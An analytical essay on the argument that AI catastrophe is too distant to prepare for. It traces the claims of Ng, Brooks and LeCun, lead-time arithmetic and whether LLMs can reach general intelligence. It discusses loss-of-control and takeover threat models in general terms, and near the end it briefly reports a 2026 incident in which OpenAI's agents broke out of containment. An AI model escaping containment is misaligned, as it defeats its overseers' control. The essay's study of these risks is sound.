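# The argument that worry about AI catastrophe is premature because large language models cannot reach general intelligence

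## The original argument that AI catastrophe is too distant to plan for

The premature-worry argument is that a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is too distant to be worth planning for now. Researchers have defended it in two forms. The distance version, the usual one before 2022, rests on the claim that general intelligence is decades or centuries away. The architecture version, which became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, rests on the claim that current AI designs cannot reach general intelligence, however impressive they look.

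Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can learn and perform about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who ran AI research at Facebook and has defended both versions of the argument, dislikes the term. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and spoke of "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Scaling means improving such a model by adding computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) without changing its basic design. When LeCun and others first called worry about AI catastrophe premature, their argument did not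 involve LLMs or scaling. LeCun has since come to argue, as TechSpot reported, that more advanced LLMs will not lead to AGI.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) distinguishes catastrophes caused by accidents or misuse, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon, from those in which a system pursues its own goals and escapes human control. Only the second kind, loss of control, typically presupposes AGI, so someone who fully accepts the argument that worry is premature still has to consider misuse.

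### Centuries, or a few decades

The argument that AI catastrophe is too distant to plan for took shape in response to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people might escape human control. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings in newspapers. Several people who built AI disagreed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that a machine able to outwit people would need to understand both them and the world, and that building one would take thousands of scientists and engineers and, "most likely, centuries".

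Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, made the comparison that people remember. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015, he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now people may have colonized Mars, and pollution there may be killing them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said that some AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", and added that he did not know. In Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he applied the same hundreds or thousands of years to general intelligence itself.

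LeCun's horizon was much nearer. In an early 2016 Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, he called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and said that if there were any risk of one, "it wouldn't be for another few decades in the future". He wrapped the whole post in a mock tag saying he was not being really serious. Muehlhauser thought the joke covered only LeCun's closing proposal to build a specialized AI solely to destroy any rogue AGI. That reading is probably right. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reports that LeCun again put human-level machines decades off, this time in a speech and with no tag. In a longer extract at OODA Loop, he says "It's not happening" of the idea that some secretive company might solve the problem in five years.

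### What the Mars comparison contains

Ng's picture combines the claims that AGI is far off, that nobody can yet do useful work on the danger, and that attention and money would do more good elsewhere. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

Distance makes work on a problem less urgent, but it does not determine whether the problem can be studied, so the forecast does not establish the claim about research. Ng's own reason was closer to ignorance. He said the danger was so far away "that I don't know how to productively work on that". LeCun made a similar point in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, calling questions about designing a machine's objectives "a little too abstract" until somebody has a design for an autonomous intelligent system.

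Others thought they had something to work on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, described his project in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a score and learns to raise it. Russell was studying the inverse problem, in which the machine watches how people behave and infers what score they seem to be pursuing, so that it can learn some approximation of human values. By the end of March 2015, about 300 research groups had applied for grants, funded by Musk, to study how to keep AI beneficial. The applications are some evidence against the view that nobody could think of anything to do, though they are not research results.

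Ng thought jobs were a more important concern than killer AI. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He was milder at a conference in March 2016. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

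Critics of AI risk have since developed this complaint into a distraction argument that covers present harms such as misinformation and biased algorithms as well as unemployment. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, hands the policy debate to technology executives and turns legislators' attention to the future, and so draws effort away from harms that AI is causing today. They find no evidence that such talk feeds hype or investment. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and more investment could in any case pay for work on both present and future problems.

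Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe raised people's concern about catastrophe but did not change their concern about current harms. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), takes this as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory agendas. Ng's complaint was about budgets, but the budgets of his day give it little support. Muehlhauser wrote in late 2014 that thousands of researchers and policy makers were working on climate change and "only a handful" on the safety of advanced AI. So few people are unlikely to have deprived the study of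 unemployment of much funding.

### Arrival time against lead time

The argument relies mostly on its forecast, which is incomplete. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, which answers Ng by name, Russell pointed out that the right time to start worrying about a serious problem depends both on when it will occur and on how long people will need to prepare a solution.

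If AGI arrives in T years and adequate protections take L years to develop and put in place, work on them must begin within T − L years. Worry is premature only if T is greater than L, and waiting d years before starting is safe only if T is greater than L + d. Since nobody knows T or L, T has to exceed L + d by enough to allow for errors in both estimates.

Suppose that AGI is 40 years away, give or take 20, and that protections take 25 years to develop. On the central estimate, work could wait 15 years and still finish in time. But if AGI arrives in 20 years, protections will be five years late even if work starts today. The table shows the years to spare in each case if the time needed for protections is also uncertain, by ten years either way. A minus sign means protections come too late.

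| | Lead time 15 years | Lead time 25 years | Lead time 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 20 years | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| AGI in 40 years | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| AGI in 60 years | 45 | 35 | 25 |

Most of the cells leave time to spare, which is why the argument appeals to people who reason from central estimates. But if arrival follows roughly a bell curve around 40 years with a standard deviation of 20, the chance that AGI comes within a 25-year lead time is a little over one in five. Waiting ten years before starting, and learning nothing in the meantime, raises it to about two in five. People would learn something while they waited, so the second figure is somewhat pessimistic. How much of this risk is tolerable depends on how bad it would be to be late, and the outcome under discussion is human extinction.

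Ng's forecast easily passes the test, because if AGI is 300 years away, a 25-year program has ample time even if the forecast is off by a century. LeCun's forecast fails because, if "another few decades" means 30 years, the margin is only five years, which is smaller than any reasonable error bar on either the time until AGI or the length of the program. Only Ng's forecast comes close to supporting the conclusion by itself, although the two sound similar.

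### The replies of the period

The people LeCun was arguing against mostly agreed with his forecast. Muehlhauser had until recently run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. He replied that "a few decades" was probably right and that he and Bostrom had been saying the same all along, yet LeCun wrote "as though he's disagreeing with someone".

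The record supports him. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), Muehlhauser had cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. He and Bostrom both thought the later years deserved more weight than the survey gave them, so they accepted a long T. They still wanted work to begin because they also expected a long L, with safety taking "several decades of careful preparation" and proving harder than managing climate change.

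The weakest part of their argument is L, the lead time, which Muehlhauser supported with comparisons but did not derive. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), he conceded that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research, or that the world might cooperate as it had on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The lead time was therefore at least as speculative as the arrival date. This uncertainty weakens the case for confident alarm, but it doesn't justify confident calm, which requires L to be short.

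Brooks thought AGI was centuries away, so his argument needed a different answer. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) observes that it would be little consolation to learn that AGI is 200 years away if safe AGI turned out to be 250 years away. This is logically sound, though nobody had argued for a lead time of 250 years. The better objection is that Brooks was too confident. He had cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, in which experts did no better than amateurs and both tended to place the event 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", yet he still predicted that it would take centuries. Sotala himself objected that the study is a reason to avoid confidence in either direction. The MIRI post adds that an observer in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that anyone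 would fly within 60 years, but would have had no basis for announcing that flight was centuries off.

In his replies, Russell compared AI with other dangers that people take seriously while they are still far off. One reply was to Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had asked Fellows of the field's main professional association when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell replied that Russell was among those who had answered "more than 25 years", and that by the same reasoning people should ignore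 climate change. They also recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction within 24 hours.

In 2019 Russell added an analogy with an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start on a defense, because it would be impossible to know in advance how long that would take. He also revised Ng's analogy. Humanity was already putting a lot of money and talent into ever more capable AI, so he argued that a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

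The asteroid analogy works well as a reply to the forecast but poorly as a reply to the claim about research. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and roughly how to deflect it, whereas Ng complained that he could not tell what he would be working on. The rewritten Mars trip is a better reply to that complaint, since travelers can study breathing before anyone has designed the ship. The analogy leaves open whether AI safety can also be studied in advance.

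Some of the disagreement was misunderstanding. In *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, Grace (2017) asked machine-learning researchers what others got wrong about AI risk. Her impression, which she called weak, was that many of them assumed nobody should worry about things decades away, so they thought anyone who worried about AI must expect it to become dangerous soon.

### The evidence for distance

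In 2015 the forecast had respectable evidence behind it. Ng pointed out that English-to-Chinese translation systems had processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. Nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which depends on examples that people have labeled. Brooks noted that a network could sort pictures of cats from other pictures without understanding what a cat is, and that the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his previous company, did not know that houses exist. Even Russell agreed that machines lacked essential abilities, such as forming abstract actions like "unlock the door" and planning with them, but he saw no clear major obstacle to human-level AI once two or three problems of that kind were solved.

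Expert opinion supported a timeline of decades much better than one of centuries. Muehlhauser cited one survey, and the philosopher Toby Ord described another in Nautilus. In that 2016 poll, AI researchers gave on average a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The figure that best supports Ng's side is Etzioni's 25% for "never", but the question was about superintelligence, which is harder to reach.

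This evidence describes a gap between what machines could do and what people can do, which nobody had a plan for closing. People could see the gap without a theory of neural networks or a proof that a particular design would fail. When Ng said that human-level AI would require "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now", he was pointing to how much remained to be done, although the remark sounds like the later argument. Even if someone had persuaded him that existing algorithms could in principle reach human level, he could still have replied that they were nowhere near it.

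Because the forecast rested on a gap, any advance that narrowed the gap counted against it, whatever design produced the advance. The passage of time also counted against it. If LeCun's few decades meant 30 years from 2016, they run out in 2046. By December 2026 that leaves 20 years, which is less than the 25-year lead time in the example above, even with no revision to the forecast.

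## How the argument was restated after 2022

By 2022 machines had closed part of the gap that Ng and Brooks had pointed to. The chatbot LaMDA conversed so well that Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared it a person. Anyone who had thought AGI was far off partly because machines were bad at language now had to explain why this progress changed so little. LeCun argued that skill with language does not lead to human-level intelligence.

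### Doubts about scaling in 2022

LeCun and Jacob Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI, responded to the Lemoine affair that August in *AI and the limits of language*, an essay for the magazine Noema. They argued that a sentence conveys little on its own, and that people understand it because they already know a great deal from watching the world and handling things in it. In their view, a model that learns only from text picks up only the knowledge that people have put into words, so it can explain long division without being able to do it. They concluded that a system "trained on language alone" would always fall well short of people, even if it trained until "the heat death of the universe".

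Browning and LeCun's claim applies only to systems trained on language alone. It did not cover Gato, a model DeepMind had already presented, which learned from images and the joint movements of robots as well as text. Some of the essay's supporting detail is now out of date, such as the estimate that LLMs have the attention span and memory of "roughly a paragraph". Browning and LeCun did not discuss catastrophe, and they gave no date for AGI.

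LeCun had taken a broader position in May, in a Twitter thread about Gato. Nando de Freitas, a research head at DeepMind, had announced that "the game is over" and that the rest was a matter of scale. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reports LeCun's answer, and *Human Level AI* (2022) reprints it in full. LeCun wrote that scaling is necessary but not sufficient, because some fundamental concepts are missing. He said that a few of them might be found soon, but that nobody knows how many are needed, and "hence, we can't predict how long it's going to take".

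LeCun already held in May 2022 that scaling would not be enough, and he inferred from this that the date was unknown. He added that the solution as a whole was "not just around the corner", which rules out little more than the next year or two. In October 2023 he used the same premise to call the debate about catastrophe premature.

Between the two statements, LeCun was mostly promoting a research program. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlined it in February, and LeCun posted the full position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, in June. The proposed machine is built around a world model, which predicts how the world will change after an action. One module proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts what each would lead to, and a cost module scores how bad each predicted result is. The machine then takes the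 first action in the sequence with the lowest cost and repeats the process. LeCun hoped that such a machine would learn most of what it knew by watching video, much as babies learn in their first months that unsupported objects fall.

In *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, a ZDNET interview from that September, LeCun compared the field's successes to a ladder built by people who wanted to reach the moon. He said he was proposing rockets, though he couldn't give the details of how to build them. He also criticized the approach of some researchers who wanted to cut video into tokens (the small units in which a model reads its input), feed them to a giant network along with text and wait for intelligence to emerge. He thought the result might be "a component" of a future intelligent system but that it lacked essential pieces.

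Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, was furious and complained in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022) that he had made nearly all of these points in a 2018 paper that LeCun had called "mostly wrong". LeCun told ZDNET that he had been saying for seven or eight years that the usual ways of training machines could not reproduce how animals learn. Doubts of this kind were several years old by 2022, but only later became LeCun's main reason for telling people not to worry.

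### The cat

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and warnings about catastrophe multiplied. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, as Brookings recounts, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June, LeCun called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous." *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) set his remark beside the fears of chief executives who thought AI could do so within five to ten years.

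He told the Financial Times in October, shortly before the British government's AI safety conference at Bletchley Park, that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could "rival a cat in terms of learning capabilities", which nobody had. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) quotes the rest of his argument, that current models did not understand how the world works and could not plan or do "real reasoning". He also said that companies were too optimistic about how close their models were to AGI, and that reaching human level would take "several conceptual breakthroughs".

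In 2016 LeCun said that any danger was a few decades away. After 2022 he instead named an event that had to come first and gave no number of years. An event is in some ways better than a number of years, since people can watch for it and there is no margin of error to argue about. But people can use it as a signal to start worrying only if it comes long enough before the danger.

LeCun's comparison between AI and cats began as advice to researchers. He told ZDNET in 2022 that machines did not yet have the common sense of a cat and asked, "So, why don't we start there?" In the Financial Times, he used the comparison to set a condition for having the debate at all, and he continued to use it that way. Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* describes a tweet in which he said that people should build something smarter than a house cat before worrying about superintelligence.

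LeCun has not said what test a machine would have to pass. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) observes that "smart" can mean many things, and that cats can't summarize the news or cite scholarly articles. LeCun's slides for a talk at Harvard (LeCun, 2024) give a clearer idea of his standard. His examples are a ten-year-old who learns to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours of practice, and any house cat, which can plan complex actions. He seems to judge intelligence by how little experience a creature needs to cope with a new situation in the physical world.

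Matching a cat's grasp of the physical world is a sensible goal for AI research, and robots in 2024 were nowhere near it, but it is less convincing as a threshold for danger. A program would not need a cat's physical skills to break into computer networks or talk people into things. LeCun would probably reply that a machine without a cat's grasp of the world could not carry out the long plans that a takeover requires. He may be right, but then people should measure planning, which a machine might learn to do in software long before it could do so in a kitchen.

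Waiting for "cat-level" AI before starting work on protections might also leave too little time. LeCun expects "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI to arrive years before human-level AI, according to OODA Loop. The 25-year program used as an example earlier would require a gap of at least 25 years, and LeCun has given no reason to expect one that long.

LeCun had already asked for a design in 2019, when he argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that existing systems didn't really pursue objectives and were "just, you know, kind of trained to do one thing". At that time he asked only for "some idea" for a design, and in 2022 he met that standard by publishing one himself. His design includes a specific place for the machine's objectives. As Meta AI described it, part of the cost module is hard-wired, cannot change through training and contains the machine's basic drives. Researchers could have begun asking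 in 2022 what that part should contain. By October 2023, however, LeCun wanted a design that could match a cat, and his 2022 outline did not qualify because most of its parts were untested.

Yann LeCun also told the Financial Times that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers could give machines a "moral character" to keep them from going rogue. If so, worry about AI catastrophe is mistaken rather than premature, and it will still be mistaken when machines are more capable. The remark about moral character is also hard to reconcile with calling the worry premature, since somebody has to work out how to build such a character and check that it holds, which is much of the work that the people he was criticizing wanted to start.

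### From 2024 to 2026

LeCun's language became blunter. In April 2024, The Next Web (2024) quoted him calling an LLM "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. He later left Meta and started AMI Labs to build world models, and the company had raised over $1 billion by April 2026. That month, he told an audience in Providence that the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also reports his estimate that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he was still calling LLMs a dead end at a conference in July.

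In May 2026, LeCun told Axios that talk of extinction was "extremely destructive" and that some high school students were depressed because they believed it (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*). He said that researchers had long been optimistic about when machines would overtake people, and that current tools would not lead to human-level AI "for quite a while". By October he was not worried "at all" about extinction, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and he blamed that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents on badly designed containment.

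LeCun grew more certain that there was no danger, but his claims about what the models could not do became narrower. In 2023 he said they were "not capable of real reasoning", and in May 2026 that they were "still not very good at reasoning". In Seoul that October, he said current AI only replays knowledge that people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This is a large exception, because people build AI out of mathematics and software. He still thought AI was not smart enough to control humanity, and he expected it to advance gradually across many fields with no sudden leap to dominance.

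He has not changed his view that machines will eventually surpass people. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he told the Financial Times there was "no question" this would happen in most areas, and the Harvard slides extend the claim to all domains. The architecture version of the argument, as he holds it, therefore allows for AGI and concerns which designs can reach it.

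### The two versions compared

The distance version and the architecture version are easily confused because they support the same advice, but evidence affects them in very different ways.

| | Distance version | Architecture version |
|---|---|---|
| What it asserts | AGI is decades or centuries away | Current designs cannot reach AGI, however far developers scale them |
| Main reason | Machines can do far less than people | LLMs lack something that general intelligence needs |
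| What it predicts | Machines stay well short of people for decades | LLMs level off below human ability, and AGI comes from another design |
| What would refute it | AGI arriving early, by any route | An LLM reaching general intelligence |
| What would leave it standing | A proof that existing algorithms could reach human level in the end | A different design reaching human level next year |

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is that only the distance version predicts when AGI will arrive. If AGI arrived in 2030, that prediction would be wrong. Someone who holds only the architecture version, that LLMs cannot reach AGI, could still feel vindicated, provided that the machine was not an LLM.

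Since 2022, the usual reason for expecting AGI soon has been that LLMs keep improving quickly. If LLMs cannot reach AGI, their improvement is weak evidence that AGI is close, and someone who believed in 2016 that AGI was decades away can go on believing it. They still need separate evidence for that forecast.

The architecture version is also hard to test in time, because its clearest refutation would be an LLM with general intelligence, and by then it would be too late to prepare. People would have to rely on earlier signs, such as an LLM doing something that LeCun's account rules out. How much such a sign counts depends on what qualifies as an LLM, and LeCun's definition is narrow. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he said that a "pure" LLM does no searching, and that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer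 pure LLMs". The distinction is fair as engineering. But if every successful addition takes a system out of the category, no amount of progress can refute the claim about LLMs, and the claim becomes less and less informative about the systems that companies sell.

### Three claims under one slogan

"LLMs won't get us to AGI" can mean at least three things, and speakers move between them without notice.

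The mildest version, which LeCun wrote in May 2022, is that scaling alone is not enough. Many people who otherwise disagree with him could accept it. It would be true even if adding one modest improvement to a large enough model soon produced general intelligence. It also has little bearing on developers' current work, since they now routinely add further training, tools and search to their models.

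A stronger claim is that *LLM-based systems with additions are not enough*. LeCun defends it too. He told Manyika that systems which produce many answers and rate them carry out only "a very primitive form" of search, and that they search through strings of words when they should search through abstract representations of the situation. This claim is much harder to establish because it has to cover memory, tools, video and anything else engineers might attach. LeCun also said in 2022 that such models might be a component of an intelligent system. That remark allows for a large LLM component plus a small missing piece, which could look very much like an LLM with additions.

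The strongest claim is that *no adequate design is near*. It covers every approach anyone is pursuing, including LeCun's. The conclusion that worry is premature depends on this claim, because the other two rule out only one route to AGI. Someone could be certain that LLMs will fail and still give AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving within the 25-year lead time through other designs.

LeCun asserts the strongest claim, at least in outline, when he says that human-level AI will not come "for quite a while". He supports it mostly with history. At Brown he said that reaching human-level intelligence was "almost certainly much harder than we think", because for 70 years AI had always proved harder than researchers thought. This is a respectable argument, but it has nothing to do with LLMs, and Brooks could have made it in 2014. The restated argument therefore relies on the distance version where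 it most needs support.

LeCun's thread of May 2022 shows the difficulty, because if nobody knows how many concepts are missing, he can't know that there are many. He may have learned something since then that let him go from "we can't predict" to "not for quite a while". But the obstacles he lists in public are mostly ones he had already named in 2022, and his own company is now working to remove them.

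### Who concludes what

Others who doubt LLMs reach a variety of conclusions, and only some of them share LeCun's.

The strongest claim is most explicit in Bouchard (2025), *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement in which many people expect AGI within a few years. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%. The post cites a finding that around three quarters of AI experts do not think scaling up LLMs will lead to AGI, but this alone supports only the mildest claim. Bouchard therefore adds that even if somebody discovered the right new approach soon, it would be very unlikely to become working AGI within seven years. The argument needs a premise of this kind, whether or not this one is true. But someone who accepted the whole post could still expect AGI in 2040, well within a 25-year lead time.

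El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reaches a conclusion closer to LeCun's by a different argument. In the classic case for catastrophe, machines improve themselves, become superintelligent and pursue lethal goals. El Louadi argues that nobody has observed any of these steps in the 60 years since the statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea. He calls current models narrow and says that regulators cannot design rules for a threat that does not yet exist, which resembles LeCun's demand for a design. But he relies on the absence of evidence so far and does not try to show that LLMs could never supply it. His table of risks puts misaligned superintelligence "5-10+ years" away and rates the chance of doing anything about it as near zero. He may only be repeating the dates of the writers he criticizes, but if he accepts them, his table describes a danger that could be five years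 away and that nobody is ready for.

Some critics consider other risks more serious. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, calls AGI a convenient fiction in NYU's *AGI's ETA*. He thinks the greater risk is a society that hands so much of its thinking to machines that it leaves little room for human excellence. LeCun said at Columbia Engineering that the main risk was a handful of companies controlling AI. Neither concern depends on when AGI arrives, and a person could hold both and still think preparation for AGI should begin now.

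Doubt about LLMs is also common among people who do not find concern premature, of whom Marcus is the best known. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he put the probability that AI needs a new paradigm at 90%, and the odds of reaching AGI by scaling the existing kinds of neural network at less than 20%. He quoted LeCun's May thread with approval and said they were "in complete agreement" on this point. He had also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that there would be no AGI by 2029. Yet in March 2023 he signed the open letter that asked labs to pause. He worries mainly about what unreliable systems can do in careless or malicious hands, so his signature is not evidence that he expects a takeover, but it shows that someone can agree with LeCun about scaling and still disagree with him about whether to act.

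Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, is the more direct counterexample because he worries about loss of control itself. He does not think LLMs will ever become AGI. He expects AGI to come from a different paradigm, with a median guess somewhat later than 2032, but still considers preparation urgent. He argues that a 10% or even a 1% chance of a danger can be enough to justify planning for it if the outcome is bad enough. He has made this argument to Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI companies Numenta and Vicarious who joined DeepMind in 2022 and who does not share his urgency. Both men came to the subject through the study of the brain, but they disagree about how much warning people will get once somebody finds a design that works, and how much they could accomplish in that time.

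## The premises the restated argument needs

As Byrnes's position shows, doubt about LLMs does not by itself make worry premature. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, states the popular argument in its barest form: LLMs can never be AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm, and "therefore" it is too far off to be worth worrying about. (A new paradigm is a change of AI design as large as the step to transformers, the kind of network behind today's LLMs, or to deep learning itself.) The post grants the claim about LLMs and attacks the "therefore". To make the conclusion follow, a skeptic needs something like this:

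1. LLM-based systems will not reach AGI.
2. No other route will reach AGI soon.
3. Catastrophe requires AGI.
4. Useful preparation can wait.

Therefore, worry about AI catastrophe is premature.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three other popular arguments against AI risk as numbered premises, and warned that they were not attributing each premise to a particular person. The same is true of the list here, which sets out the premises the conclusion requires, though a given skeptic may not have all of them in mind.

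The claims about LLMs and about other routes to AGI together imply that AGI will not come soon. If catastrophe requires AGI, catastrophe will not come soon either, and if preparation can wait, nobody loses anything by starting later. The term "LLM-based systems" has to include models with tools, memory and search, because those are what companies build.

"Soon" has to cover the time preparation takes plus however long people intend to wait, so a skeptic who thinks preparation is quick needs only a fairly modest forecast. But a forecast that AGI won't arrive in the next ten years doesn't justify a delay that is safe only if AGI is several decades away.

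### What skeptics leave out

Most public statements of the argument give the claim about LLMs and the conclusion, with few premises connecting them. In a typical example, a May 2026 interview with Axios, LeCun said that "this" would not lead to human-level AI "for quite a while". He seems to have meant current tools, but readers who equate AI with LLMs will take the remark as a forecast about AGI.

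In his October interview with Forlini, LeCun blamed the break-in by OpenAI's agents on poor containment, called such incidents "totally preventable", and said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may be right, but none of these claims depends on what LLMs cannot do. They are also a problem for the view that preparation can wait, because if labs cannot contain agents that LeCun considers unintelligent, they have work to do before anybody builds intelligent ones.

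The same jump appears in arguments that aren't about architecture. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Fortune (2025), he argued that those narratives had assumed one leading model would suddenly take off toward AGI, whereas he saw vigorous competition. Such competition is evidence against that scenario, but AGI might still arrive more slowly or through several competing developers.

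LeCun sometimes addresses other routes. His estimate at Brown, that researchers might at best be on a good path within five years, covers every design but extends only to 2031. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) quotes him as saying in the same lecture that "nobody knows how to do hierarchical planning", which is organizing a long task as a series of smaller ones. This is better support than AI's record of proving harder than expected, because his own approach has to solve that problem too. But the fact that nobody could solve it in April 2026 doesn't show whether a solution will take two years or thirty.

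LeCun also gave his listeners reasons to take another route seriously. On one slide, he told them in red capitals not to work on LLMs if they were interested in human-level AI. He said that his work was "enabling the next AI revolution" and that he wanted his company, AMI Labs, to become the main provider of intelligent systems. A founder can consistently believe in an approach and expect it to take decades. But a skeptic who relies on LeCun's authority about LLMs should notice that he has raised over a billion dollars for an alternative.

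### Adding up the routes

Pick a date. Let p be the chance that LLM-based systems reach AGI by then, and let q be the chance that some other route does so by then if LLM-based systems do not. The chance of AGI by that date is

p + (1 − p)q

The second term is multiplied by 1 − p because the other routes matter only in cases where LLMs fail to produce AGI. Suppose that p is 0.10 and q is 0.25. LLMs produce AGI in 10% of cases, and something else produces it in a quarter of the remaining 90%, or 22.5%, for a total of 32.5%. If LeCun persuaded everyone about LLMs and p dropped to 0.01, the total would fall only to about 26%.

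The table gives the total for a few other values. All of these numbers are illustrations and none is an estimate.

| | q = 0.25 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10 | 32.5% | 11.8% |
| p = 0.01 | 25.8% | 3.0% |
| p = 0 | 25.0% | 2.0% |

The bottom row matters most because no argument about LLMs alone can push the total below q, not even a mathematical proof that no LLM-based system could ever become AGI. To get down to 3%, a skeptic has to be about 98% confident that nobody will make another approach work by the chosen date. Bouchard, who puts the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%, has to put both p and q below that figure. For comparison, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a 25% chance that the next new paradigm will arrive within three to five years, though a new paradigm is not yet AGI.

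The claim about LLMs can still greatly lower the estimate of someone whose worry rests mainly on LLMs. If someone thinks p is 0.40 and q is 0.05, the total is 43%. If they become convinced that p is really 0.01, the total drops to about 6%. Many people became worried after 2022 because they watched LLMs improve, and if that is their whole reason, LeCun's argument addresses it. The argument has much less effect on someone like Byrnes, who always expected AGI to come from something other than LLMs.

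Changing the definition of an LLM does not change the total. Suppose that 8 of the 10 percentage points in the original p came from systems that LeCun would not count as "pure" LLMs. On his definition, p falls to 0.02, but those 8 points now count as another route, so q rises from 0.25 to about 0.31 and the total is still 32.5%.

A harder complication is that p and q are not independent. If LLMs fail because intelligence is much more difficult than anyone thought, the other routes will probably fail too. Cutting p to 0.01 might then bring q down to 0.15, for a total of about 16%. But if LLMs stall, money and researchers will move to other approaches. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that labs would spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already had. If that raised q to 0.30, the total would be about 31%, hardly less than the original total.

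So it matters why a skeptic thinks LLMs will fail. General pessimism about AI lowers both p and q. LeCun makes the more specific complaint that LLMs lack a world model, which his company is trying to build. A complaint like that is a good reason to lower p but a rather poor reason to lower q.

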